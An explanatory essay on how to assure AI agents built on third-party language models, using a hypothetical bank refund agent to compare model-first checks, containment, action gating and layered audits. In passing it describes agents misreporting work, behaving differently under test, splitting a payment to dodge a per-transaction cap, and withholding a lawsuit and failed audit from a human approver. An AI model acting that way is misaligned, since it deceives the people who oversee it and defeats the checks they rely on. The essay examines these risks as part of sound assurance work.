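# Assuring AI Models Before the Agents Built on Them: A Layered Approach to Compliance

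## Models, agents and pipelines, and what it means to assure them

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained model to interpret its input and choose actions, then carries out those actions through other software, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. This underlying model is usually a general-purpose language model, a program that takes in text and produces text and that many unrelated products can share. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process routine paperwork, and most firms that sell agents did not train the models inside them. For the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, Leon Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 prominent agents as of December 2025. They found that only the frontier laboratories (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and Chinese developers ran their own models, and that most of the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini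 families.

It is hard to show that an agent follows the rules when the model that chooses its actions came from someone else, who may not let outsiders inspect it. One view is that nobody can show that such an agent complies until someone has checked the model. Others would instead check the whole deployed system, or each action as it happens.

### One complaint, from input to action

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the customer's account and can issue refunds of up to $200. The bank bought the agent from a software vendor, which rents the model from an AI laboratory and accesses it over the internet. This kind of arrangement is ordinary.

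A customer writes in to say that the bank charged her the same $35 fee twice. The vendor's software puts her complaint into a block of text for the model, along with a list of tools and standing instructions (the "system prompt") that set out the agent's role and the bank's refund policy. The list gives a short description of each tool and a schema that specifies its inputs. The refund tool, for example, takes an account number and an amount. The software sends this text to the laboratory's computers, and the model produces an output.

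The model outputs only text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and somebody's code has to run the operation. In the bank's case, the model first outputs a request to look up the account. The vendor's software extracts the account number, queries the bank's database, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then outputs a request to refund $35. The software runs that too, if its own checks allow it, and sends back the result. The model then outputs an apology with no tool request, so the loop ends and the software forwards the apology to the customer.

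So the model ran three times and the vendor's code accessed the bank's systems twice, but the model itself was never connected to the bank's money.

Everything in this story apart from the model is the harness. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, defines it this way: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." The harness includes the system prompt, the tools, the code that runs the loop, the permissions and checks, and memory. The harness needs memory because a model does not by itself retain what happened in earlier steps. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness tracking which tools the agent has used and what they returned.

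Usage of these terms varies. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates the scaffolding (the instructions and tools the model works from) from the harness (the machinery that runs the agent). For assurance, a broad sense of "harness" that covers both is more useful, because a change to either can change what the agent does. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that EU law does not define "agent".

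The line between model and harness is also less clear than LangChain's rule implies. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the model can search several times before the customer's software receives anything. Anthropic also publishes tool schemas for a few common operations and has trained the model on them, so the model calls those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A laboratory can therefore supply part of the harness and train the model to use it.

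### Where the $200 limit lives

A harness sets both an agent's *action-space* and its *autonomy*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority distinguishes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much a human is involved. The bank could shrink the action-space by removing the refund tool, or keep the tool and reduce the autonomy by having an employee approve each refund.

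The $200 ceiling can sit in either place, and a great deal turns on which. Suppose it is a sentence in the system prompt: "Do not refund more than $200." The ceiling then holds as long as the model follows the sentence. Now suppose instead that the bank's payment system rejects any refund above $200 that arrives with the agent's credentials. The model can output a request for $5,000 and nothing will happen. Limits of this sort, which software outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs, are *containment*. (Both versions look identical in a sales demonstration.)

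*Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, teaching notes from a computer science course at Florida Atlantic University, asserts that the lines of code in a harness shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does. This is plausible for what an agent *can* do, since an agent with no refund tool cannot issue refunds. It is much less obvious when the agent decides which customers get refunds, because the harness may do little more than pass the complaint to the model.

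A *deployment* is one configuration of model version, harness, tools, credentials and environment that one organisation runs for one purpose. If a second bank buys the same product and sets the ceiling at $2,000, it has the same model and perhaps the same code, but a different deployment.

### Joining agents together

A pipeline is a set of models, agents or ordinary programs in which the output of one becomes the input of another. IMDA describes three common patterns for joining agents. In a sequential set-up, they work one after another. In a supervisor set-up, one agent coordinates specialists and calls them as tools. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. For example, accountants at PwC Singapore use three agents in a mostly sequential workflow to draft sections of internal reports, and a human expert reviews the draft before anyone relies on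 it.

The bank might put a sorting agent before the refund agent, to separate complaints about fees from complaints about fraud, and a program after it to write up each case for the records. An advantage is that each agent can have its own narrow permissions, so the sorting agent doesn't need access to accounts. The drawback is that the refund agent now works from another agent's output. If the sorting agent summarises "I think I may have been charged twice" as "customer was charged twice", the refund agent receives the customer's suspicion as fact. This is harder to notice when a supervisor agent calls the specialist agents, because to the supervisor each specialist looks like any other tool that takes a request and returns a result.

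### What assurance is

Assurance is evidence and argument that give someone who relies on a system justified confidence in a stated claim about it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation. The definition in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, requires good grounds to believe that a system is trustworthy in the setting where it runs and that it works "as claimed". The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases assurance on claims supported by argument and evidence.

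The important words are "as claimed". Nobody can assure an agent in general. Consider two claims the bank might like to make:

- *The agent never issues a refund of more than $200.* If the payment system enforces the ceiling, the evidence is the code or configuration that enforces it, plus some attempts to get past it. The model barely comes into it. The vendor could swap in a much worse one and the claim would still be true.
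- *The agent refunds only customers whom the bank really overcharged.* This depends on how the model reads complaints, including complaints from people who are lying and complaints with instructions to the agent hidden in the text. No single check in the payment system settles it.

Evidence for one of these claims provides almost no support for the other. The wording of a claim also matters. The $200 claim would still be true if the agent paid one customer $200 five times in an afternoon. Evidence also needs an argument connecting it to the claim. If the agent handled 500 test complaints correctly, that supports the claim about overcharged customers only to the extent that real complaints resemble the test complaints.

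Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes the transcript (the full record of outputs and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). A flight-booking agent may report that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The article's sample test for a refund agent checks the transcript for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation, and separately checks that the refund went through. Passing such a test is evidence about the agent, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved well or the harness caught its mistakes, which matters once either one is replaced.

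People often use "assurance" interchangeably with "governance", "compliance" and "validation", which mean different things. Governance concerns who makes decisions and who answers for the results. At the bank, that includes which executive approved the agent, who can switch it off, and who explains a bad refund to the regulator. Compliance means meeting a particular rule, whether from a legislature or the bank's own policy manual. Validation means testing whether a system is fit for a stated use.

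An agent can satisfy one of these and fail another. An agent that broke no rule but turned away half the customers with a good case would be compliant but unfit for its job. Another might judge complaints very well but fail to keep the logs the law requires. Assurance can serve any of the three, since "this agent complies with rule X" and "this agent is fit for handling fee complaints" are both claims that need evidence.

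### Who can see what

Four parties recur in these arrangements. The *model supplier* develops the model and provides it to others. The *agent builder* wraps a harness around it. The *deployer* uses the resulting system under its own authority. (EU law defines these roles in its own way and attaches duties to them.) An *independent assessor* examines some or all of this for someone who wants an outside opinion. Real supply chains are often longer, and IMDA adds platform providers, tool providers, and end users.

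One firm can hold several roles. A bank that wrote its own harness would be both builder and deployer. Tencent, one of IMDA's case studies, develops models and builds a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that its own engineers use. In the refund example, separate firms hold the roles, which makes it easier to see what each firm knows. The vendor in this example hosts the harness, and the bank controls its own accounts and payment system.

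| Party | Can see | Cannot normally see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory (model supplier) | The model's internals, its training data and the laboratory's own tests; the text that reaches the model, as far as the contract allows | The code behind the vendor's tools; whether the refund reached the customer | The model, including new versions and the retirement of old ones |
| Software vendor (agent builder) | The harness, the prompts, and the transcript of each case | The model's internals and training data | Prompts, tools, checks, and which model the agent calls |
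| Bank (deployer) | Complaints, accounts, refunds actually paid, and whatever documents the vendor supplies | The model's internals; often the prompts and harness code | Credentials, the ceiling in the payment system, human approvals, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the others agree to show | Everything else | Nothing directly; the assessor can report problems or decline to vouch for the system |

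No row covers everything. The laboratory knows the most about the model but can't see what happens to the money, and the bank is in the opposite position. Anthropic says explicitly that when a customer writes its own tool, the model receives the schema and the returned result, but never the code in between. If the refund tool reports success when the payment failed, the laboratory can't detect the error from its side.

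The assessor has the weakest position in principle, and assessors report that it is weak in practice too. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance firms say that lack of access to information about AI systems hinders their work. The firms they assess may withhold it for commercial reasons or because they are unsure what they can safely share. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents they studied, and no published internal safety results for 25. They looked only at public material, so some of this testing may have been done but not published. Buyers of models are not obviously better placed. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much model developers disclose,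 fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) writes that under the EU's AI Act, a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model. The builder needs enough information from the provider to test the complete system. What counts as enough is unsettled, and in January 2026 NIST was still asking the industry which documents from model developers would help downstream firms.

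### The question

Starting with the model and starting with the system both have respectable support. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, describes a growing recognition that safety is a property of the system at least as much as of the model. It also calls the safety of the base model "crucial" and treats choosing a model as a developer's first step. These positions are compatible, but they don't settle what the bank must have before it switches the agent on.

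Suppose the vendor's agent passes every test the bank can devise, and the payment system rejects anything over $200. Does somebody still have to check the model before the bank can show that the agent complies? If so, should the laboratory, the vendor, the bank or an assessor do it? The laboratory can see inside the model but is also selling it. The vendor chose the model, and the bank is accountable for the refunds. The assessor sells the bank only an assessment, but may get to see very little of the model.

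## The argument that models should be assured first

The argument that somebody must check the model before anyone can show that the agent complies has four premises: claims about an agent assume things about its model; tests of the agent cover too few situations to expose a hidden defect in the model; one model serves many agents; and checks on an agent often use a model themselves. No single paper sets out the whole argument. Its premises come from different sources, and several of the people who hold one of them would reject the conclusion.

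### The premises and who holds them

The bank claims that its agent refunds only customers whom the bank overcharged. An argument for that claim has roughly three steps: the vendor's software gives the model the full complaint and the right account records, the model correctly decides whether those records show an overcharge, and the software then pays only what the model requested. The second step is about the model, and good harness code can't make it true. IMDA points out more generally that agents inherit the known faults of language models, such as invented facts, bias and a weakness for instructions hidden in text. *The EU AI Act*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), goes further and argues that companies building on a general-purpose model have limited control over their own products, because a black box that somebody else trained largely determines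 the outcome. That claim is too strong for the bank's $200 ceiling, but about right for the decision about who gets a refund.

A numerical example illustrates the premise about testing. Suppose the model goes wrong on one complaint in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual way of writing dates. If the vendor tests the agent on 500 randomly chosen complaints, there is about a 95% chance that the agent will handle them all correctly and the vendor will miss the defect. A bank with 100,000 complaints a year would then run into it about ten times a year. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that an agent's possible failures are open-ended and nobody can list them at design time, so testing alone can't give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems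 and Financial Stability*, add that a system may detect a test and behave differently during it. Adding ordinary test cases doesn't solve that problem.

But this premise also applies to tests of the model. A laboratory that runs a million prompts is still sampling, and it knows less than the bank does about what the bank's customers write. So the premise favours checking the model only if the check uses something other than more samples, such as an examination of the model's internals or training data. The position paper argues for assurance while the agent runs and doesn't conclude that the model should come first.

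The premise about sharing has the longest history. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and warned that everything built on such a model inherits its defects. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that sharing is hard to avoid because these models cost so much to train that developers can justify the expense only by reusing them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of the problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it, because everyone then makes the same mistakes.

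The vendor might add a second model that reads each proposed refund and blocks the doubtful ones, or might have a model grade the 500 test transcripts. If the checker is the same model the agent runs on, it may well have the same blind spot. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of forecasting agents had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. Ten agents on one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models to about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, so buying the checker from another laboratory may help less than hoped.

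These figures probably overstate the problem for the bank. If two forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both miss, even if neither is defective. Comparing a complaint with a ledger depends much less on luck.

There is also more than one way to respond to the overlap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company called RobotCorp. It lists the objection that tests written by the company's agent are used as evidence but are also the agent's own output. It proposes a register of everything the agent wrote that enters the evidence, with a separate check for each item, and a requirement that the agent neither wrote nor modified the tools that produce the evidence. None of this involves examining the model's internals. The bank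 can likewise get evidence about the model that does the checking, or it can move the check to something that isn't a model, such as a database query.

### Three things "first" can mean

"Assure the model first" might mean that evidence about the model is logically necessary, that this evidence has to come earlier in time, or only that the model is the cheapest place to start. People switch between these claims, although they need quite different support.

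The claim of logical necessity is false for the $200 ceiling, because the payment system alone enforces it. It is only partly true for the claim about overcharged customers. The step about the model's decisions needs support, but that support could come from the agent itself. If bank staff reviewed 50,000 of the agent's real decisions and found them correct, they would have good evidence about the model in the one setting the bank cares about, without examining the model separately. Separate evidence is necessary when observing the agent can't settle the question, as with very rare triggers or a model that behaves differently under test.

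The claim about timing is weaker still if taken strictly. Suppose the bank tests the agent in March and gets the laboratory's documents in June. By July it has the same evidence as if it had done them in the reverse order. The order does matter in practice, because the vendor wastes work if the model later turns out to be unsuitable, and customers bear the risk if the agent is already live. It is strictly necessary only when a model grades the tests, because somebody has to check that model before relying on its grades.

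Early evidence also becomes outdated. Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version of the underlying model as a reason to validate again, because one update can simultaneously change the likelihood of a harmful action, its reach and the chance of undoing it. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, placed only 14 in its category for validity over time, compared with 105 for behaviour.

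The claim about cost is the most defensible. CFG argues that a single general-purpose model can end up in hundreds of specialised systems, and that applications multiply faster than enforcement agencies can follow. This is a good argument for a regulator, but a much weaker one for a bank with one agent, which would pay for a check that mostly benefits others. It also assumes that somebody knows how to check a model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy, and conceded that specific systems with specific users are easier to reason about than a model with any number of unforeseen uses.

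### When better evidence about the model pays off

A little probability shows what the argument depends on. Let A be "the agent behaves acceptably" and M be "the model meets its specification", meaning the supplier's statement of what the model should do. Then

P(A) = P(A|M)P(M) + P(A|not M)(1 − P(M))

where P(A|M) is the probability that the agent behaves acceptably given that the model meets its specification. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Set P(A|M) at 0.99 throughout, and suppose that work on the model raises P(M) from 0.90 to 0.99.

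| P(A) if the model falls short | P(A) when P(M) = 0.90 | P(A) when P(M) = 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (weak containment) | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.035 |
| 0.98 (strong containment) | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.001 |

The gain equals the rise in P(M) multiplied by the gap between P(A|M) and P(A|not M). That gap is 0.39 with weak containment and 0.01 with strong containment, so the same effort on the model produces a gain 39 times smaller when containment is strong. The bank starts with an average of 490 bad outcomes in every 10,000 complaints. Work on the model alone cuts that to 139, containment alone cuts it to 110, and both together cut it to 101. With these numbers, if the bank could do only one, it should choose containment.

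But containment can't always be that good. The gap is tiny for the $200 ceiling but wide for the claim about overcharged customers, because software can't easily tell when the model has misread a complaint.

The gap can also be small because the specification doesn't cover anything relevant to the agent's task. Suppose the laboratory promises that its model writes correct code and won't help anyone build a weapon. The bank learns very little about refunds from knowing that the model keeps those promises, so P(A|M) and P(A|not M) are close together before anyone adds any containment. Evidence about the model is then of no use to the bank, however strong it is.

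The benefit of checking models comes from rejecting bad ones or getting the supplier to repair them, since a check alone doesn't improve a model. P(M) rises from 0.90 to 0.99 only if the model passes a check that it could have failed. For example, a check would raise P(M) this much if it passed every sound model and one in eleven unsound models. If the check approves every model, P(M) stays at 0.90.

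Tests of the agent also say something about the model. Suppose that an unsound model leads to acceptable behaviour in 60% of cases, and a sound one in 99%. Then each acceptable case favours the sound model by a factor of 1.65, and five in a row raise P(M) past 0.99. A defect that blatant doesn't need a special check of the model. With strong containment, the same conclusion takes about 240 acceptable cases, because the harness catches the model's mistakes before they reach the outcome. Containment thus makes evidence about the model less necessary and, at the same time, harder to get by watching outcomes. (The bank can recover much of it by logging what the harness blocked.)

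This arithmetic does not cover a model that handles every ordinary complaint well but fails badly on a rare one. The agent's good record is almost no evidence that the model lacks such a defect, and the case for examining the model directly is strongest here, provided that someone has a method that would find the defect.

### One defect in twenty agents

Now suppose, again for illustration, that the bank runs 20 agents, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious defect this year. In one case, every agent uses a different model and the defects are independent. In the other, all 20 use the same model and any defect is in that model.

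| | Independent defects | One common defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defective agents | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is defective | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that five or more are | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 are | Practically zero | 5% |

The averages are identical, and the bank with one model has more years without any trouble. But its staff can only cover for one or two broken agents, and they can't cope if the agents for complaints, fraud and payments all go wrong in the same week. Most real organisations fall between these two cases, because each agent also has its own defects in its prompts and tools.

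The argument from cost also looks strongest here. The check described above catches ten out of eleven unsound models. Running it once on the shared model cuts the average number of defective agents from 1 to 0.09. At the bank with 20 models, a single check cuts the average from 1 to about 0.95, and the bank would need to check all 20 models to reach 0.09.

However, if the model check misses the defect, it gives false assurance about all 20 agents. Testing a single agent can also produce the same saving as testing the model in isolation. If the tester finds the fault and someone realises that it is in the model, the finding applies to the other 19 agents as well. Not everyone would accept one result as evidence for all 20 agents. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that does not allow evidence to transfer from one deployment to another.

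Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, analyze correlated risk more fully. They apply the reasoning banks use for loans. A thousand loans to unrelated borrowers are safer than one big loan, but much less so if a recession would hit every borrower together. In their simulation, a single agent needs the equivalent of a $2,245 reserve against a bad outcome at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because good outcomes for some agents offset bad outcomes for others. With 256 agents on one shared model, it falls only to $782 each, about five times as much. They chose all of these parameters for illustration, so the dollar amounts apply only to this example.

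They also prove that adding agents doesn't remove the problem. In a simplified form of their theorem, each agent's loss is a common shock plus a loss of its own. The shock has size S and happens with probability p, and the agents' own losses average μ. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of cases (the worst 5%, say, when τ is 0.95). If p is no larger than 1 − τ, then the expected shortfall of the fleet's average loss approaches

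S × p / (1 − τ) + μ

as the number of agents grows, whereas the ordinary average loss is only S × p + μ. With S = 1, p = 0.03, τ = 0.95 and μ = 0.15, the worst-case figure settles at 0.75 against an average of 0.18. Without the common shock it would fall all the way to the average.

In response, Nagaraj and Lee recommend that organisations depend less on any one model and make it impossible for agents to take catastrophic actions, rather than that they inspect models. But inspection could also help, because in their formula the excess over the average loss is proportional to p. A check that made a common defect half as likely would halve the excess. Spreading agents across several models could help less than expected if models from different laboratories err together as often as the forecasting studies suggest. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents on entirely different models can fail together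 if they defer to one another more under stress, and checking each model separately would not reveal this.

### Govern the action instead

The most serious rival to all this gives up on judging the model. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that institutions don't monitor a doctor's reasoning. Before anyone fills a prescription for a controlled drug, they require a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. He proposes the same for agents:

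1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central hub issues a random identifier for that request along with a list of the facts it needs confirmed.
2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent service. Each statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge it or reuse an old one.
3. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. Unless the rule permits the action, the hub refuses.
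4. The hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

At the bank, a $35 refund might need a signed statement from the billing ledger that the same fee appears twice, and another from the payment system that nobody has refunded it yet. For duplicate fees, the claim about overcharged customers then rests on two database lookups, even though it had seemed to need evidence about the model. In the formula, the gate closes the gap between a sound and an unsound model for this claim, which a spending cap could never protect. The argument that model evidence is logically necessary therefore fails where trusted records can settle whether an action is right.

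Many complaints depend on facts that no ledger records, such as a customer's claim that a branch employee promised to waive the fee. The gate also can't catch wrongful refusals, because an agent that turns a customer away never requests an action for it to examine. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. The scheme covers only the actions that an organisation has designated, and it verifies that a service signed a statement, not that the statement is true. The delay and expense may be out of proportion for routine work. An agent can also break a harmful goal into steps that each pass the gate.

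*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues for the same view more strongly, calling for a contract that the system enforces and that doesn't depend on trusting the model. Its evidence is a survey of 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, sorted by the harness layer that could have prevented or mitigated each one. It discusses a New York attorney who filed a brief with six fake citations that a language model had described as real. A lookup in a legal database would have caught them, but a model that didn't invent cases would also have prevented the problem. Even if sorting incidents by harness layer shows that a better harness would have been enough, it doesn't show that evidence about the model would have been useless.

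*Article 14 at runtime*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes a related legal argument. It reads the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act as requiring evidence for each action an agent takes, because agents do harm through their actions. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless by itself, but the three in sequence amount to data theft. The essay calls for every consequential action to be allowed, denied or sent to a person, and for that decision to be recorded with an honest statement of uncertainty. A reviewer should treat a risk score of 0.4 differently if the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.45 than if it is 0.15 to 0.85.

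Remy Wehrung replied in the comments that the earlier question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the essay, answered that nobody can test the justification for a permission without a record of what the agent did with it. They eventually agreed that evidence from design and evidence from operation complement each other, which seems right. But the bank still has no live actions to record when it decides whether to switch the agent on. A supervised trial would produce some, but a trial is another sample, and it will tend to miss the one complaint in 10,000.

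Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* criticizes the practice of checking actions one at a time, because a series of compliant actions can produce a noncompliant result. In one example, which resembles the loophole in the bank's $200 ceiling on a larger scale, an agent with a cap of $1,000 per transaction makes a $5,000 payment in five transfers. In another, an agent with permission to open individual customer records opens 200 of them and assembles a database that no employee may export.

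This is a good objection to naive checks, but it isn't yet an argument for examining the model. Forrester describes one fix that ties each payment to its invoice and allows only one payment per invoice. This works without any understanding of the agent's plan, but somebody has to foresee the trick. Another of Forrester's examples is much harder to fix from outside. An agent that needs a procurement manager's approval for a supplier tells her about the low price, the fast delivery and the existing relationship, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. She reasonably approves. The human check ran as designed, but it failed because the model chose what she saw. A list of facts that every request must include would help with lawsuits and audits, but not with anything the list omits. Evidence about whether the model reports honestly would be very useful here.

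### Validate the application for its users

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, raise a different objection to the model-first view. They see an agent as an application, much like any business software a company subscribes to. It succeeds only if its users and the people it acts for can validate it for their own purposes. They doubt that a model's general performance, however good, could validate a particular company's agent.

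Part of their case is that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets four steps right in a row only about 66% of the time. The rest is about who knows what:

- The supplier trained the model on general sources, so the model lacks information about the company's private circumstances.
- The application's designer depends on a model that the supplier can change at any time, and has to keep verifying that the application still works.
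- The people the agent serves need confidence in their own use of it, and the supplier's general guarantees can't provide that.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The 18 experts interviewed for *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, said that checking outputs in isolation isn't enough and that validation has to judge behaviour in context. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one harness to another, so a model's general grade may not apply to a specific product.

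This establishes that evidence about the model is insufficient, but it may still be necessary. *Beyond Component Testing* agrees that tests of the parts are not enough to validate an agent, yet still counts them as necessary. Benthall and Clark's own point about changing models also supports the need for this evidence, because if an update can disrupt the application without warning, the bank needs to know when the model changed and what changed in it.

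Their boldest claim is that good validation may make the large model dispensable. Once a company has written down precisely what it wants, smaller and more interpretable programs can often do the job. Both authors work at Monitaur, an AI governance company, so they have some stake in validation being the hard part. Their doubts about the reasoning ability of language models have also become much less convincing since October 2025, though the argument about information doesn't depend on them. They are surely right about duplicate fees, since the bank could define a duplicate and let an ordinary program find it. That removes the model from the claim, which is better than assuring the model. The complaint from the customer with the story about the branch employee is harder to handle this way, and complaints like hers are a large part of the reason to buy an agent.

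The vendor still needs a language model for those complaints, and being able to switch models doesn't remove the need for evidence. For models to be interchangeable, validation would have to catch a rare defect in whichever model the vendor chose next, and 500 test complaints will usually miss a one-in-10,000 defect in any model.

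## How the layers are ordered and how evidence passes between them

A vendor that can't find a rare defect by testing its own agent has to rely partly on evidence from someone who examined the model more closely. But the laboratory didn't design its tests for bank fees, so the vendor and the bank have to work out which results apply to refunds. Layered schemes are meant to organise this work by dividing the checking into levels, and the better ones specify what must pass from each level to the next.

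### Three audits for language models

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Auditing Large Language Models*. They wrote shortly after ChatGPT launched, when most products built on language models produced text and left any action to people. Their scheme had three audits, each done by independent outsiders.

| Audit | What the auditors examine | What they need | What they produce |
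|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The company that develops the model: its quality management, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | A full report for the directors, with parts of the evidence passed to regulators and to developers who build on the model |
| Model | The model after its initial training and before release, for properties such as robustness and truthfulness | The model's parameters and its training data | A report on the model's limitations |
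| Application | A product built on the model: whether its purpose is legal, and how it affects people over time | Usually only the product's inputs and outputs, and published information | Logs of the product's effects in use |

Mökander and colleagues maintain that the audits give effective assurance only together, because each depends on something another supplies. An application auditor can't check whether a product respects the model's limitations until a model auditor has written them down. A model auditor can find biased training data, but can't determine whether a product discriminates unlawfully, since that depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Monitoring products is of little use if the model's developer has no process for acting on the results, and only a governance audit would reveal that the process is missing.

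The scheme is based on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on trials, and it leaves open who should carry out the audits. Governance and model audits would be compulsory for every developer, but application audits only in selected cases. Limiting application audits this way is harder to defend now that the application may be an agent that can move money.

### What later schemes added

Mökander and colleagues also considered auditing the organisations that build on models, but decided there were too many. *What Can You Actually Assure in AI*, by Resaro, a firm that sells assurance, starts with the organisation that will use the system. A hospital would have to show that it has the staff and procedures to run a diagnostic tool responsibly before anyone examined the tool. This order makes some sense for the bank too. If nobody there reads the agent's logs, good evidence about the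 model won't help much when something goes wrong.

In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), who are also promoting their own software, describe four levels of governance: model, pipeline, runtime and compliance. By "pipeline" they mean the process of building and releasing software, not a chain of agents. One of its purposes is to ensure that the model in use is the one that was audited. The 2023 scheme paid little attention to this, yet an audit is of limited use to a vendor whose software calls a different version of the model.

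In finance, *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes four layers, ranging from software modules beside each model to monitoring agents hosted by regulators. The regulators' agents would collect anonymised data from many firms, so they could detect the same fault at several banks at once, which no single bank can do.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats the model as a black box and has no layer for it. Instead, it puts three checks between the model's plan and the agent's actions: whether the plan fits the user's instructions and the rules, whether the agent may act under current conditions, and whether each movement stays within physical limits. Its example is a care-home robot, and the movement check has no obvious counterpart when an agent issues a refund.

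A "layer" can be an organisation, a piece of technology or a moment in time, so comparing the schemes doesn't produce one correct list. *AI Safety* (2026) addresses this by treating the boundary of assurance as relative. An agent complete with its harness can be the system under assurance and later become a component of something larger. PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) applies the same idea to record-keeping. Each agent gets its own identifier and validation history, and so does the assembled system. Anyone who reuses an agent must check that the earlier assumptions still hold. The rule for moving from one layer to the next therefore matters more than the number of layers.

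### Guarantees and assumptions

Engineers have a rule for this, which they call a contract. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply it to agents. A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component's behaviour. The component satisfies the contract if everything it can do falls within

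G ∪ (not A)

In other words, whenever A is true, G must be true as well. When A is false, the contract requires nothing.

They illustrate this with a refund agent. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only up to the authorised limit. If the service wrongly authorises $5,000 and the agent pays it, the assumption has failed but the agent has kept its guarantee. If the service authorises $200 and the agent pays $5,000, the agent has broken its guarantee. The bank loses money in both cases, but different teams have to fix the problem.

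Between a laboratory, a vendor and a bank, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The laboratory states what the model does, under which assumptions, and with what evidence.
2. The vendor compares each assumption with the way its agent will use the model. The assumption may hold, it may fail, or nobody may know.
3. If nobody knows, the vendor runs a new test. If the assumption fails, the vendor restricts the agent so that it holds, adds some other protection, or picks another model.
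4. Someone with the authority to refuse decides whether the agent goes ahead, goes ahead with limits, or stops. This decision is the *gate*.
5. The vendor then gives the bank a guarantee about the agent, along with every assumption that the vendor couldn't settle itself, and the bank repeats the comparison.

When an assumption fails, the laboratory's evidence no longer supports the claim, though the agent will not necessarily misbehave. The three-layer position paper describes this all-or-nothing rule as too brittle for language models and proposes contracts in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. That would require a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and no one has a suitable one for language, where changing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it.

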